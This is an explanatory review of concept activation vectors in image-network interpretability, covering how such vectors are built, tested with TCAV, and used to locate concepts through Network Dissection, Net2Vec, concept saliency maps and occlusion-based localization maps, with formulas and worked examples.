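# Detecting and locating a chosen concept in a single input with concept activation vectors

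## What a concept activation vector is, and what detecting and locating a concept mean

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents a concept a person has chosen, such as stripes, buildings or anger. CAVs are used in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a trained network computes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced them because an image classifier operates on pixel values and long lists of intermediate numbers, while the people who have to check it think in terms of stripes, wheels and faces. The user defines a concept by collecting examples of it. The network needs no retraining, and the concept does not have to be one of the labels it learnt.

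Suppose a classifier labels a photo "zebra". An engineer wants to know whether the network detected stripes in this photo, where it detected them, and whether they influenced the label. An older tool, the saliency map, colours each pixel by its influence on the label. It might highlight the animal's flank, but a flank has stripes, fur and an outline, and the map can't separate the stripes from the rest. A concept activation vector (CAV) lets the engineer ask about the stripes alone, but each of the three questions needs a different calculation.

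### Layers, channels and positions

An image network computes its label in stages called layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called its activations. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide across the input, and each filter produces a grid of values, called a feature map or channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The layer's output is a block of C channels, each with H rows and W columns. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports that this block holds 100,352 values after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional classifier. These values form 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 positions each. Listed in order, a photo's activations at this layer are the coordinates of a single point, z, in a space with 100,352 axes.

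The 7 × 7 grid keeps a rough layout of the photo. Neighbouring positions in ResNet50's last grid lie 32 pixels apart, so it is tempting to read the top-left position as a report on the top-left 32 × 32 pixels. But each position draws on a much larger area, its receptive field. For a plain chain of L layers, where layer l has filters of width $k_l$ that move $s_l$ steps at a time (the stride), the receptive field is this many pixels wide:

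$$r_0 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i + 1$$

Two layers with filters of width 3, the first with a stride of 2, give a receptive field 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 pixels wide. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a width of 483 pixels for ResNet50. The network usually takes photos 224 pixels wide, so even a corner position can depend on the entire photo.

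Pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more paths to the output than pixels near its edges. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical area. A 7 × 7 map stretched to the size of the photo should therefore be blurry but roughly right.

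Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this on individual photos. They picked one grid position, altered the photo in up to 500 small steps to push that position's activations towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. For a photo of a bear, some positions in a ResNet101 depended on the head or an ear, and others on the whole body plus the background. In deeper face-recognition networks, positions in the top row of the grid depended on the middle of the face. These are a few example pictures, not a statistic, but they show that a position can depend on pixels other than those beneath it. They are compatible with the bell curve because, as *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) points out, a typical area of influence does not identify the pixels that drive a feature in one particular image.

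### Making the vector

The engineer starts with two sets of photos, one with stripes (fabrics, fences, animals) and one without, called the negatives. Kim and colleagues used random photos as negatives. In one of their experiments, 30 images per concept from a search engine were enough, while Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60. The choice of negatives affects what the vector captures. Against random photos, a vector for stripes may partly capture "textured surface". If the negatives are dotted and meshed textures, the classifier has to learn what distinguishes stripes from those textures.

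Next, the engineer runs every photo through the frozen network and records the activations at one layer. A CAV applies only to that layer. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers recognised colours well throughout the network, while their accuracy for objects rose in the later layers. The recorded activations form two sets of points, Z⁺ for the photos with stripes and Z⁻ for those without, and there are two common ways to compute a direction from them.

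One is to train a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine (SVM) or logistic regression. It looks for weights v and a bias b such that

$$v \cdot z + b > 0 \ \text{ for } z \in Z^+, \qquad v \cdot z + b < 0 \ \text{ for } z \in Z^-$$

The dot product v·z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The points where v·z + b = 0 form a flat boundary between the clouds. The CAV is the vector v, which is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side.

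With 100,352 axes and a hundred or so photos, a boundary that separates the training photos perfectly almost always exists. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tried 148 concepts on ResNet50 with 50 photos on each side and got perfect separation for all of them. A perfect fit to the training photos is therefore not evidence that the classifier detects the concept, and it has to be tested on photos it has not seen. When the separation is perfect, plain logistic regression also never settles on a length for v, because making v longer always improves the fit slightly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore divide both v and b by the length of v, which gives v a length of 1 without moving the boundary.

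The other way needs no training. Take the mean activation of each cloud and subtract:

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

This gives a direction but no bias, so the engineer has to choose a threshold. After scaling v to length 1, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues put the threshold halfway between the two means as measured along v, since that gave the best accuracy in their trials:

$$t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^+ \cdot v + \mu^- \cdot v\right), \qquad b = -t$$

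Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the striped photos average (5, 2) while the others average (1, 5). The difference is (4, −3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, −0.6). The means project onto v at 2.8 and −2.2, and their midpoint is t = 0.3. For a new photo with activations (4, 3), the concept score, v·z + b, is 3.2 − 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.1. The score is positive, so the photo is on the striped side, 1.1 units from the boundary.

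In theory, the two recipes can produce vectors that point in the same direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues subtract the mean of all examples from the mean of the concept examples, which gives the same direction as the difference of means. They show that this direction matches the SVM's if both sets of activations are Gaussian with equal spread along every axis, and if the layer has so many axes that nearly every example helps determine the SVM's boundary. Real activations don't fully meet these conditions, but across seven networks the two kinds of vector still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

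Mean-based vectors are more stable than SVM ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues redrew the random photos 30 times and compared the resulting vectors. On ResNet50, the average similarity was 0.82 for the mean-based vectors and only 0.40 for the SVM ones, although both kinds told concept photos from random ones about equally well (89% and 87%). Two SVM vectors for stripes could therefore detect them equally well but point in noticeably different directions. Using more examples makes the vectors more stable. In experiments on census records, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the variance of mean-based CAVs falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of examples.

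### Presence, place and effect

Detecting a concept means determining whether it is present in a given input. For the zebra photo, the engineer uses v and b to compute the concept score, v·z + b, and checks whether it exceeds zero.

Locating a concept means finding which parts of the input carry the evidence for it. The score alone doesn't show this, because it is one number for the whole photo. But the score is a sum with one term for every channel at every grid position. Grouping these terms by position, or tracing the score back through the network to the pixels, produces a concept map, which is a heatmap over the photo.

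Contribution asks how much the concept's presence affected the output. Here the concept score is no use, because it takes no account of anything the network does after the chosen layer. Write h(z) for those remaining steps, from the activations to the network's raw score for "zebra". Kim and colleagues measured the directional derivative

$$S(z) = \nabla h(z) \cdot v$$

which is the rate at which the zebra score rises when one nudges the activations a little towards stripes. (They used its sign, counted over many photos, to test whole classes.) It is a measure of sensitivity, and it is easy to mistake for something else. Nothing in the formula measures how striped the photo is. After ResNet50's last convolutional layer, for instance, the network only averages over the 49 positions and applies one linear layer, so the gradient is identical for every input. The derivative for stripes then has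 the same value for a zebra and for an empty beach. A measure of contribution has to combine the amount of the concept in this photo with the effect of that amount on the output.

A CAV can correctly detect a concept in an input while relying on evidence far from where the concept appears. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a CAV for "building" and found that it often responded to the upper corners of the photos, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Likewise, if most of the engineer's striped examples were animals on grassland, grass would raise the score for stripes. Whether a CAV represents the chosen concept at all is a separate problem.

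Finding the stripes on the zebra's flank also doesn't show whether they contributed to the network's output. The engineer trained the classifier separately, after the network was finished, and Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, warn that the network need not use the same features as such a classifier. ResNet50 distinguishes a thousand labels, so it could carry information about stripes because they help it recognise tigers, and still recognise this zebra by its mane and ears.

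*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses the distinction to test automatic grading of spoken language for bias. It examines properties of a response that should not affect the grade, and counts one as a sign of possible bias only if a classifier can recover it from the activations and its CAV also aligns with the direction in which the predicted grade rises. Testing only whether a property is recoverable would also flag properties that are represented in the activations but have no effect on the grade.

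### The assumption that a concept is a direction

All of this assumes that the layer encodes the concept as a direction, so that a photo with more stripes has activations further along v, whatever else it shows. Researchers call the general form of this idea the linear representation hypothesis. It combines the claim that a flat boundary separates the activations of photos with the concept from those of photos without it, and the claim that adding the concept shifts the activations the same way in every kind of photo. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) note in *Do vision models know that three is three?* that the first claim holds for many modern models but does not guarantee the second.

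They tested the second claim on 46 vision models. One concept was the step from two to three, which they showed as handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within each kind of image, they paired a "two" with the most similar available "three" and took the difference between their activations. These differences pointed the same way more than expected by chance, in every model and for every kind of image. But the direction learnt from one kind of image carried over to another in only 46.9% of cases. The share was 81.7% for "ancient to modern" and 18.3% for "dry to wet".

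A CAV for stripes learnt from fabrics might therefore do poorly on animals, and a low score on the zebra photo could reflect the choice of examples. But models whose directions were more consistent within one kind of image also tended to share them across kinds, and models trained on images with captions did better than those trained on labels. Sonthalia and colleagues measured the final embeddings, while many CAVs come from earlier layers, where the pattern may differ.

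Some concepts are not represented as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples from language models, including the days of the week, whose representations form a circle in GPT2-small and Mistral 7B. A flat boundary can still separate one day from the rest of the circle, so a probe (a small classifier of the kind described above) may detect "Wednesday" well. But pushing the activations further along the probe's vector moves them off the circle and does not strengthen the concept.

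The survey also describes a case in which the result depended on how the researchers defined the concept. They trained linear probes on a network that had learnt from records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" (belonging to the player to move) and "your stone" (belonging to the opponent) reached 99%. If the researchers had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the network did not encode the board linearly.

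Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept definition and dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A negative answer therefore gives the engineer weaker evidence than a positive one. A score below zero means the photo does not score as striped along this direction in this layer, but the network may still encode the information in another form.

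## 2017–2018: concepts learnt from whole images and from segmentation masks

What a concept activation vector captures depends on the labels used to learn it. A label for a whole photo indicates only that a dog is somewhere in it, while a segmentation mask marks every pixel of the dog. Researchers built methods on both kinds of label in 2017 and 2018. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than 30 methods, lists one method of each kind among the field's foundational work.

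### TCAV: labels for whole images

Kim and colleagues used labels for whole images. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), trains its linear classifier on a layer's activations, flattened into a single list of C × H × W values. Each channel therefore has an independent weight at every position, so the classifier has to learn from its examples that stripes can appear anywhere.

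To find out how a class depends on the concept, Kim and colleagues start from the directional derivative of the previous section, $S(z) = \nabla h(z) \cdot v$. In the earlier example, v = (0.8, −0.6). If the gradient of the zebra score for one zebra photo is (2, 1), then S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a step of length 0.1 towards stripes raises the score by about 0.1. If the gradient for another zebra photo is (0.5, 1), then S = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the same step lowers the score.

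The TCAV score for a class is the share of its photos with a positive derivative:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of all photos with label k. With only the two photos above, the score would be 0.5. The formula uses only the sign of the derivative, so 0.001 counts as much as 5. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards stripes raises the model's output for "zebra" in nine out of ten zebra photos, even if only slightly. After ResNet50's last convolutional layer, the gradient is the same for every photo, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

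Even a set of random photos produces a CAV and a score, so Kim and colleagues trained each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random photos, and kept the concept only if a t-test showed that its scores differed from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, they used this test to reject CAVs for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras in one layer. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes were consistently the most important of the textures they tried.

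They also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. At grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The score is a useful clue about the class, but it doesn't identify the patients whose aneurysms raised the grade.

### Captions written into the pictures

To check the scores, Kim and colleagues needed networks for which they knew the right answer. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one, such as the word "cab" at the bottom. A noise level p set how often a random word replaced the correct caption. At p = 0 the caption always named the class, so a network could classify the picture from the caption alone. At p = 1 a random word replaced every caption, so the captions didn't help with classification.

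Four networks were trained at different noise levels and tested on pictures without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the picture, and if its accuracy dropped, it had relied on the caption. CAVs were then made for the picture and for the caption, using images in which all the pixels outside the caption had been shuffled for the caption CAVs.

For cabs, all four networks had relied more on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the result varied by network. Accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This is decent evidence that the score follows what a network uses, but it comes from only four networks and two of the three classes. Captions are also an easy case, because a printed word looks nothing like a cucumber, whereas a concept like grass is much harder to separate from the animals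 that stand on it.

In the second part of the experiment, Kim and colleagues showed saliency maps from these networks to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise, in six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps and rated, on 10-point scales, how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

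Saliency maps led people to the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were also very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a bad result for saliency maps, but it isn't a direct comparison with TCAV, because nobody in the study rated TCAV scores, and people might misread those too.

For a single image, TCAV gave a derivative, which measures sensitivity to the concept rather than the amount of it in the image. The CAV on its own was more useful for detection. Kim and colleagues took photos they had not used in training and ranked them by the cosine similarity between each photo's activations and a CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits in the training photos. They showed the ranked pictures but did not measure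 how often a similarity cut-off would have identified the concept correctly.

Neither number indicates where the concept is in the image. The training labels contained no positions, and according to Schwalbe's review, it is hard to locate a concept from image-level information alone. Several groups still tried from 2019 on.

### Network Dissection: one filter as a detector

The mask-based work started from the simpler idea that a single filter might already detect a concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to label the filters of trained networks automatically. They merged five image collections into a dataset called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts ranging from colours to whole scenes. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

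Most of Broden's labels are segmentation masks, but textures and scenes have only whole-image labels. Stripes are a texture, so a method couldn't learn from Broden's labels where the stripes on a zebra are. Objects such as dogs have masks, so they are better examples from here on.

A filter produces a grid of numbers, and Bau and colleagues turn that grid into a segmentation in three steps:

1. They run all the images through the network and find the threshold $T_k$ that filter k exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
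2. For a given image, they enlarge the filter's grid to the size of the mask, with smooth transitions between neighbouring values.
3. They mark every pixel where the enlarged grid reaches $T_k$. The marked pixels form the predicted region $M_k(x)$.

Then they compare this region with the true mask $L_c(x)$ for concept c. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area. Bau and colleagues add up both areas over the dataset before they divide:

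$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

If a dog covers 100 pixels and the filter marks 100 pixels, 50 of them on the dog, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues called a filter a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. This is a very low threshold, which two regions of equal size reach when they share about 8% of their area. It was adequate for counting detectors and comparing networks, and other thresholds left the order of the networks stable. But for an engineer with one photo, calling a filter a dog detector by this standard is a weak claim.

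Human raters also checked the labels for AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable filters in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted more of the descriptions written by people, 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first. Part of the gap in the first layer arises because Broden has too few words for the simple patterns found there.

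To test whether individual filters are special, Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation, which mixes every channel with all the others but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so a trained filter is far more likely to match a concept than a random mixture of filters is. The test doesn't show whether a mixture chosen for the concept would match it better than a single filter.

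### Net2Vec: a weighted sum at every position

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained such mixtures. They kept the thresholds from Network Dissection and learnt one weight per filter:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

$A_k(x)$ is the grid of filter k for image x. The term in brackets is 1 at positions where the filter exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. A position counts as "dog" if this value is above ½, which happens exactly when the weighted sum is positive.

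Suppose three filters have the weights 2, 1 and −1.5 for "dog". At a position where only the first and third filters exceed their thresholds, their weights sum to 0.5, so the position counts as dog. If only the second and third filters exceed their thresholds, the sum is −0.5 and the position doesn't count as dog. Using a single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

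The weights w form a vector in the space of channels, and the same vector applies at every position. For a layer the size of ResNet50's last, this vector has 2,048 weights, whereas a flattened CAV has 100,352. Unlike in TCAV, each position in each photo is a separate training example, labelled by the mask. A dog usually fills a small part of the photo, so the training loss counts dog pixels more heavily.

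Fong and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet with the 682 Broden concepts that have masks. In the first convolutional layer, the weighted sum segmented 91.6% of the concepts at least as well as the best single filter. The share fell with each layer, to 75.7% in the last one. When they trained similar vectors only to recognise whether a concept was in the image, the share was between 85% and just over 90% in every layer. For some colours, the combination was up to four times as good as the best filter.

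In the last layer, a single filter still did better for about a quarter of the concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found two causes. Some concepts had few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, and the weights overfitted. Others covered on average less than 1% of the image, which made training unstable on a coarse grid. Both are problems with learning the weights, so they don't show that one filter contains the whole concept.

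Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts can be segmented and recognised using only some of a layer's filters. They retrained the weights with just the most heavily weighted filters. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, segmentation was best with 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognition stopped improving at around 50 filters for most categories and at around 15 for scenes.

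Many filters also respond to several concepts. One filter in that layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. A high value from this filter is evidence for a farm animal, but identifying which one requires other filters.

Fong and Vedaldi also computed the IoU for each image separately, which gave the most important result for detection in a single input: the best single filter scored 0 on many photos that contained the concept, often because it never exceeded its threshold anywhere in the photo. The dataset-wide IoU obscures much of this because it pools the pixels, so a few large, well-segmented dogs can outweigh many small ones that the filter missed. The weighted sum gave recognisable outlines of dogs and aeroplanes even in some of the photos with its lowest non-zero scores.

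Fong and Vedaldi trained and scored the segmentation vector for each concept only on images that contain that concept. The vector for "dog" therefore had to separate dogs from surroundings such as lawns and sofas, but seldom from cats. A good IoU shows that the vector can outline a dog in a photo that has one, but not that it would leave a photo without a dog unmarked.

This may explain why the segmentation and whole-image vectors for "dog" had different nearest neighbours. The segmentation vector was closest to "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81. The whole-image vector, which was also trained on photos without dogs, was closest to "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). The two kinds of label thus produced noticeably different directions for the same word in the same layer.

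### Wider windows and single images

Net2Vec judges each position by the activations at that position alone. A patch of black could be a tyre, a nostril or a shadow, and the neighbouring positions would help to decide. Schwalbe and Schels (2020) therefore enlarged the window, as Schwalbe describes in her review. Write $z_p$ for the list of C activations at position p, and W for the set of steps from p to the positions in the window. The concept score at p is then

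$$s(p) = \sum_{\delta \in W} w_\delta \cdot z_{p+\delta}$$

plus a bias where there is one. If W contains only the position itself, this is Net2Vec without its thresholds. A 3 × 3 window has nine times as many weights. Schwalbe and Schels also changed the target and predicted the centre points of object parts instead of their outlines. They could calculate these points from existing masks, so the change needed no new labels. The price of a wider window is that the evidence for a wheel at one position may come from the road next to it, which makes the concept map harder to interpret.

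Mikriukov and two co-authors went the other way and fitted a separate vector to every image. The method first went by the name GCPV and later became local concept embeddings. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, argue that a single vector for "car" averages over cars that the network represents in different ways. By their account, 50 to 100 training images are already enough to blur the smaller groups. For each image x with mask c they look for

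$$v_x = \arg\min_v \ \mathcal{L}\big(P(v; x),\, c\big), \qquad P(v; x) = p\Big(\sum_k v_k A_k(x)\Big)$$

The function p resizes the weighted sum of channels to 100 × 100 pixels, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the resized sum is from the mask, again counting errors in the smaller area more heavily. The learnt weights separate this car from this background.

The vector depends heavily on the background. Mikriukov and colleagues give the example of a cat on a fluffy sofa. If fluffiness is everywhere in the photo, it can't separate the cat from its surroundings, so the vector has to rely on other features. The same cat on a tiled floor could get a different vector. For this reason, they don't expect a vector to work on other images.

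The vectors become informative when many are compared. Mikriukov and colleagues computed them for 3,212 segmented objects in photos from MS COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, and clustered them. Vectors for near, middle-distance and distant cars formed separate clusters. In DETR, a transformer that detects objects, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, and some clusters mixed bicycles with motorcycles. A vector far from all the others of its concept can indicate a wrong label or an unusual photo. Engineers can use these findings to look for things the network might confuse.

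None of this detects a concept in an unlabelled input, because fitting the vector requires the mask for that very image, and the mask already shows that there is a car and where it is. The quality of the fit is also weak evidence, because it was measured on the training data. In five of the six networks tested, the fitted vectors reproduced their own masks with an average IoU between 0.55 and 0.77, depending on the layer.

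How much the linear model overfits depends on the layer, though Mikriukov and colleagues expect little overfitting because it is linear. ResNet50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels and only 49 positions, so some vector can almost always reproduce any pattern drawn on the grid, whether or not the pattern follows an object. Learning something about new photos requires averaging the vectors of a cluster and testing the average on photos not used in the fit. Mikriukov and colleagues do use such averages for new images, so the method again relies on shared vectors, one for each group of cars.

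### What the labels cost

Kim and colleagues needed a web search and 30 pictures to define a new concept. This worked for textures and for abstract categories such as "CEO", which have no outline to draw.

Masks take more work, so researchers mostly used concepts that existing datasets already covered. When Mikriukov and colleagues wanted to include capybaras, an animal their networks had not seen in training, they needed 165 photos with hand-made masks. Masks didn't reduce the number of photos needed either, as Net2Vec's failures with fewer than 100 images show. A mask labels every position in a photo, but all the positions on one dog show the same dog in the same light.

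A vector trained on masks can outline the concept in a new, unlabelled photo with one weighted sum per position. TCAV had no comparable way to locate a concept. Training on whole images includes photos without the concept, so it yields a threshold for deciding whether the concept is present. Net2Vec's segmentation training never tested such a threshold. In 2018, the best way to find out both whether a photo contained a dog and where the dog was would have been to train two vectors, one on whole images, with cats among the negatives, and one on masks. In 2025, researchers directly tested whether masks also make a vector represent the concept more faithfully.

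## 2019–2023: tracing a concept score back to the input

From 2019, several groups made concept maps using vectors trained on whole images, without masks. They treated the concept score like one of the network's outputs and looked for the pixels that raise it. Saliency maps already did this for class scores such as "zebra", so the groups only had to apply the existing tools to the concept score.

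Write z(x) for the activations of photo x at the chosen layer. The concept score is then a function of the pixels, s(x) = v·z(x) + b, and there are two common ways to ask about a part of the photo. One is the gradient, the rate at which the score rises when pixel p becomes slightly brighter. The other is occlusion, which covers a region R and records how far the score falls:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p} = v \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial p}, \qquad \Delta_R = s(x) - s(x_R) = v \cdot \big(z(x) - z(x_R)\big)$$

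Here $x_R$ is the photo with the region covered. The gradient and the drop in score from covering a region can disagree. Suppose the score rises with the contrast of the stripes up to some level and then stays flat. On a zebra with very clear stripes, the gradient is zero because a slight change in contrast doesn't affect the score, but covering the stripes lowers the score. Like TCAV's derivative, the gradient measures sensitivity, not amount.

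Because the bias b drops out of both formulas, a map doesn't show whether the score is above the threshold. Both methods will produce a map even for a photo of an empty beach, so the engineer has to check the score first.

Both methods also work at layers that no longer have a spatial grid, such as the channel averages just before ResNet50's final layer. A CAV for these averages has no positions, but its score still depends on the pixels, so the engineer can trace the score back to them.

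### Concept saliency maps

*Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models* (Brocki and Chung, 2019) used the gradient to trace a concept score back to the input in variational autoencoders (VAEs). These networks compress each input to a short list of numbers and learn to rebuild the input from that list. A VAE has no classes, so it has no class score for an ordinary saliency map to be computed from.

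Brocki and Chung trained a VAE on CelebA, about 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces labeled for 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". The VAE compressed each 128 × 128-pixel photo to 400 numbers. For each attribute, they used 2,000 images to compute the concept vector as a difference of means, and took the plain dot product as the concept score. Then they computed the gradient of this score with respect to every pixel.

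Plain gradients make noisy maps, so the researchers tried two methods that filter the gradient on its way back through the network. Guided Backpropagation blocks negative gradients at every layer. Rectified Gradient multiplies a unit's activation by its incoming gradient and lets the gradient through only if the product exceeds a threshold. For example, an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2 give a product of 0.1. Rectified Gradient with a threshold of 0.2 would block this gradient, but Guided Backpropagation would let it pass because it is positive.

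The maps often matched intuition, clearly highlighting eyebrows and hats. For smiles, however, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the mouth and chin, while Rectified Gradient highlighted the teeth and cheeks. Both maps were for the same concept score, so the filter partly determined where the smile appeared to be. The evidence is also limited, because Brocki and Chung showed the photos with the highest concept scores and did not measure how well the maps overlapped with the attributes. They also cite a proof that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, so a map may look like a face because of the method rather than the concept.

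Brocki and Chung's second dataset had no ready-made labels. It contained the activity of up to 16,573 genes at 267 spots in a slice of a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that processes smell. They treated each gene as one input, arranged its values as a 32 × 32 picture, and trained a smaller VAE on these pictures.

To define a concept, they chose a gene known to be active in one tissue layer, such as *Penk* in the inner layer, and averaged the compressed representations of the 50 genes most correlated with it. They made vectors for three layers this way. For the gene *Itm2b*, the inner-layer map highlighted the inner spots and left the outer layers almost blank. This is an encouraging example of a concept defined without labels, but they judged this map by eye too.

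### Why dark glasses disappeared

The face maps had a recurring fault. For "eyeglasses", they highlighted the right region of the face but left the glasses themselves dark. To find the cause, Brocki and Chung pasted blue or black squares into photos and made a concept vector for each colour. They scored 20,000 photos per colour, half of them with a square, and for both colours the scores separated the photos with a square from those without. The map showed the blue square clearly but only parts of the black square's edges, so the gradient method had failed to locate a square that the concept score had detected.

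Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, traced the fault to the last step of Rectified Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. A black pixel has the value 0, so it always scores 0 in the saliency map. They trained a classifier to recognise whether a photo contained a black box, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. The box was the only useful evidence, yet every pixel inside it scored 0.

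Removing the multiplication made both the box and the dark glasses visible. Rescaling the pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5 did not help, because 0 then represents a middle grey, and the maps missed parts of great grey owls instead.

### Concept Localization Maps

*Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) compared gradients with occlusion on ordinary classifiers and measured the results against the concepts' known positions.

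Their gradient version first discards most of the layer's activations. It computes a threshold from the 90th percentile of the CAV's weights, which keeps roughly the tenth of the activations that matter most to the concept classifier. It then adds random noise to the photo 15 times and computes a gradient for each noisy copy. Write $g_{p,j}$ for the gradient at pixel p in copy j. Lucieri and colleagues combined the N = 15 gradients in two ways:

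$$m_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_{p,j}^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad m_p = \mathrm{Var}_j\,(g_{p,j})$$

SmoothGrad² is the mean of the squared gradients across the noisy copies, and VarGrad is the variance of the gradients. If the gradient at a pixel is 3 in every copy, SmoothGrad² gives 9 and VarGrad gives 0. If the gradient keeps switching between 1 and −1, both give about 1. VarGrad is therefore high for pixels whose gradient changes a lot under noise, and low for pixels whose gradient is large but steady.

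Neither formula keeps the sign, so a pixel that lowers the activations looks the same as one that raises them. The formulas as printed also take the gradient of the retained activations rather than the concept score. The CAV therefore determines which activations are included, but not the size or sign of their weights. This may be one reason why the gradient maps often highlighted shapes other than the one in question.

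The simpler occlusion version covers a 30 × 30 pixel square of the photo with black, runs the altered photo through the network and computes the concept score again. Then it moves the square by 10 pixels and repeats. The regions that lower the score most when covered are the evidence for the concept.

This method takes more computing time than the gradient version. In a photo 224 pixels wide, the square fits at (224 − 30)/10 + 1 = 20.4 places per row, rounded down to 20, and at 20 places per column. One map therefore takes 400 forward passes, plus one for the uncovered photo, whereas the gradient version takes 15 passes forward and back. Steps of 5 pixels would make the map finer but take 39 × 39 = 1,521 passes.

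The result also depends on the size of the square. A square much larger than the concept gives a blurry map. When the square is much smaller, most of the concept stays visible at every step, as many of a zebra's stripes do when one 30-pixel square is covered, and the score may hardly fall.

### A test with known positions

Lucieri and colleagues generated their own pictures so that they would know where each concept was. Their Simple Concept DataBase (SCDB) imitates photos of skin lesions. In each picture, a large coloured shape on a black background represents the lesion, and smaller shapes inside it represent medical signs. The small shapes vary in colour, size and rotation, and are semi-transparent, so they can overlap. More shapes lie outside the large one as distractions.

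Combinations of small shapes determine which of two classes a picture belongs to. For instance, a hexagon with a star indicates the first class and a star with a tripod indicates the second, so a star alone does not determine the class. Two of the ten concepts, the cross and the line, are unrelated to the class. The dataset has 7,500 pictures for the classifier, another 6,000 for training the concept vectors, and a mask for every concept in a picture. Each mask is the smallest circle that encloses the shape.

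They trained three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and SE-ResNeXt-50, which they rank as the most complex. From each map they kept only the values above its 98th percentile, about 2% of the picture, and compared this region with the mask. They included every picture that contained the concept, even if the concept classifier had missed it. Occlusion did better than both gradient versions in all three networks. The best average recalls, the share of the true circle that the map covered, were:

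| Method | Average recall over ten concepts |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 68% |
| Gradients, SmoothGrad² | 38% |
| Gradients, VarGrad | 36% |

With occlusion, recall was above 80% for most of the concepts that determined the class. Choosing 2% of the picture at random would give a recall of about 2%, so even the gradient maps did better than chance.

The best average IoU was only 26%, also from occlusion. This is partly because each map marks a fixed 2% of the picture. If a shape's circle covers 1% of the picture, a map that includes the whole circle still marks twice as much as it should, so its IoU can't exceed 50%. The circles also contain areas outside the shapes, so a map that matched a thin triangle exactly would lose recall.

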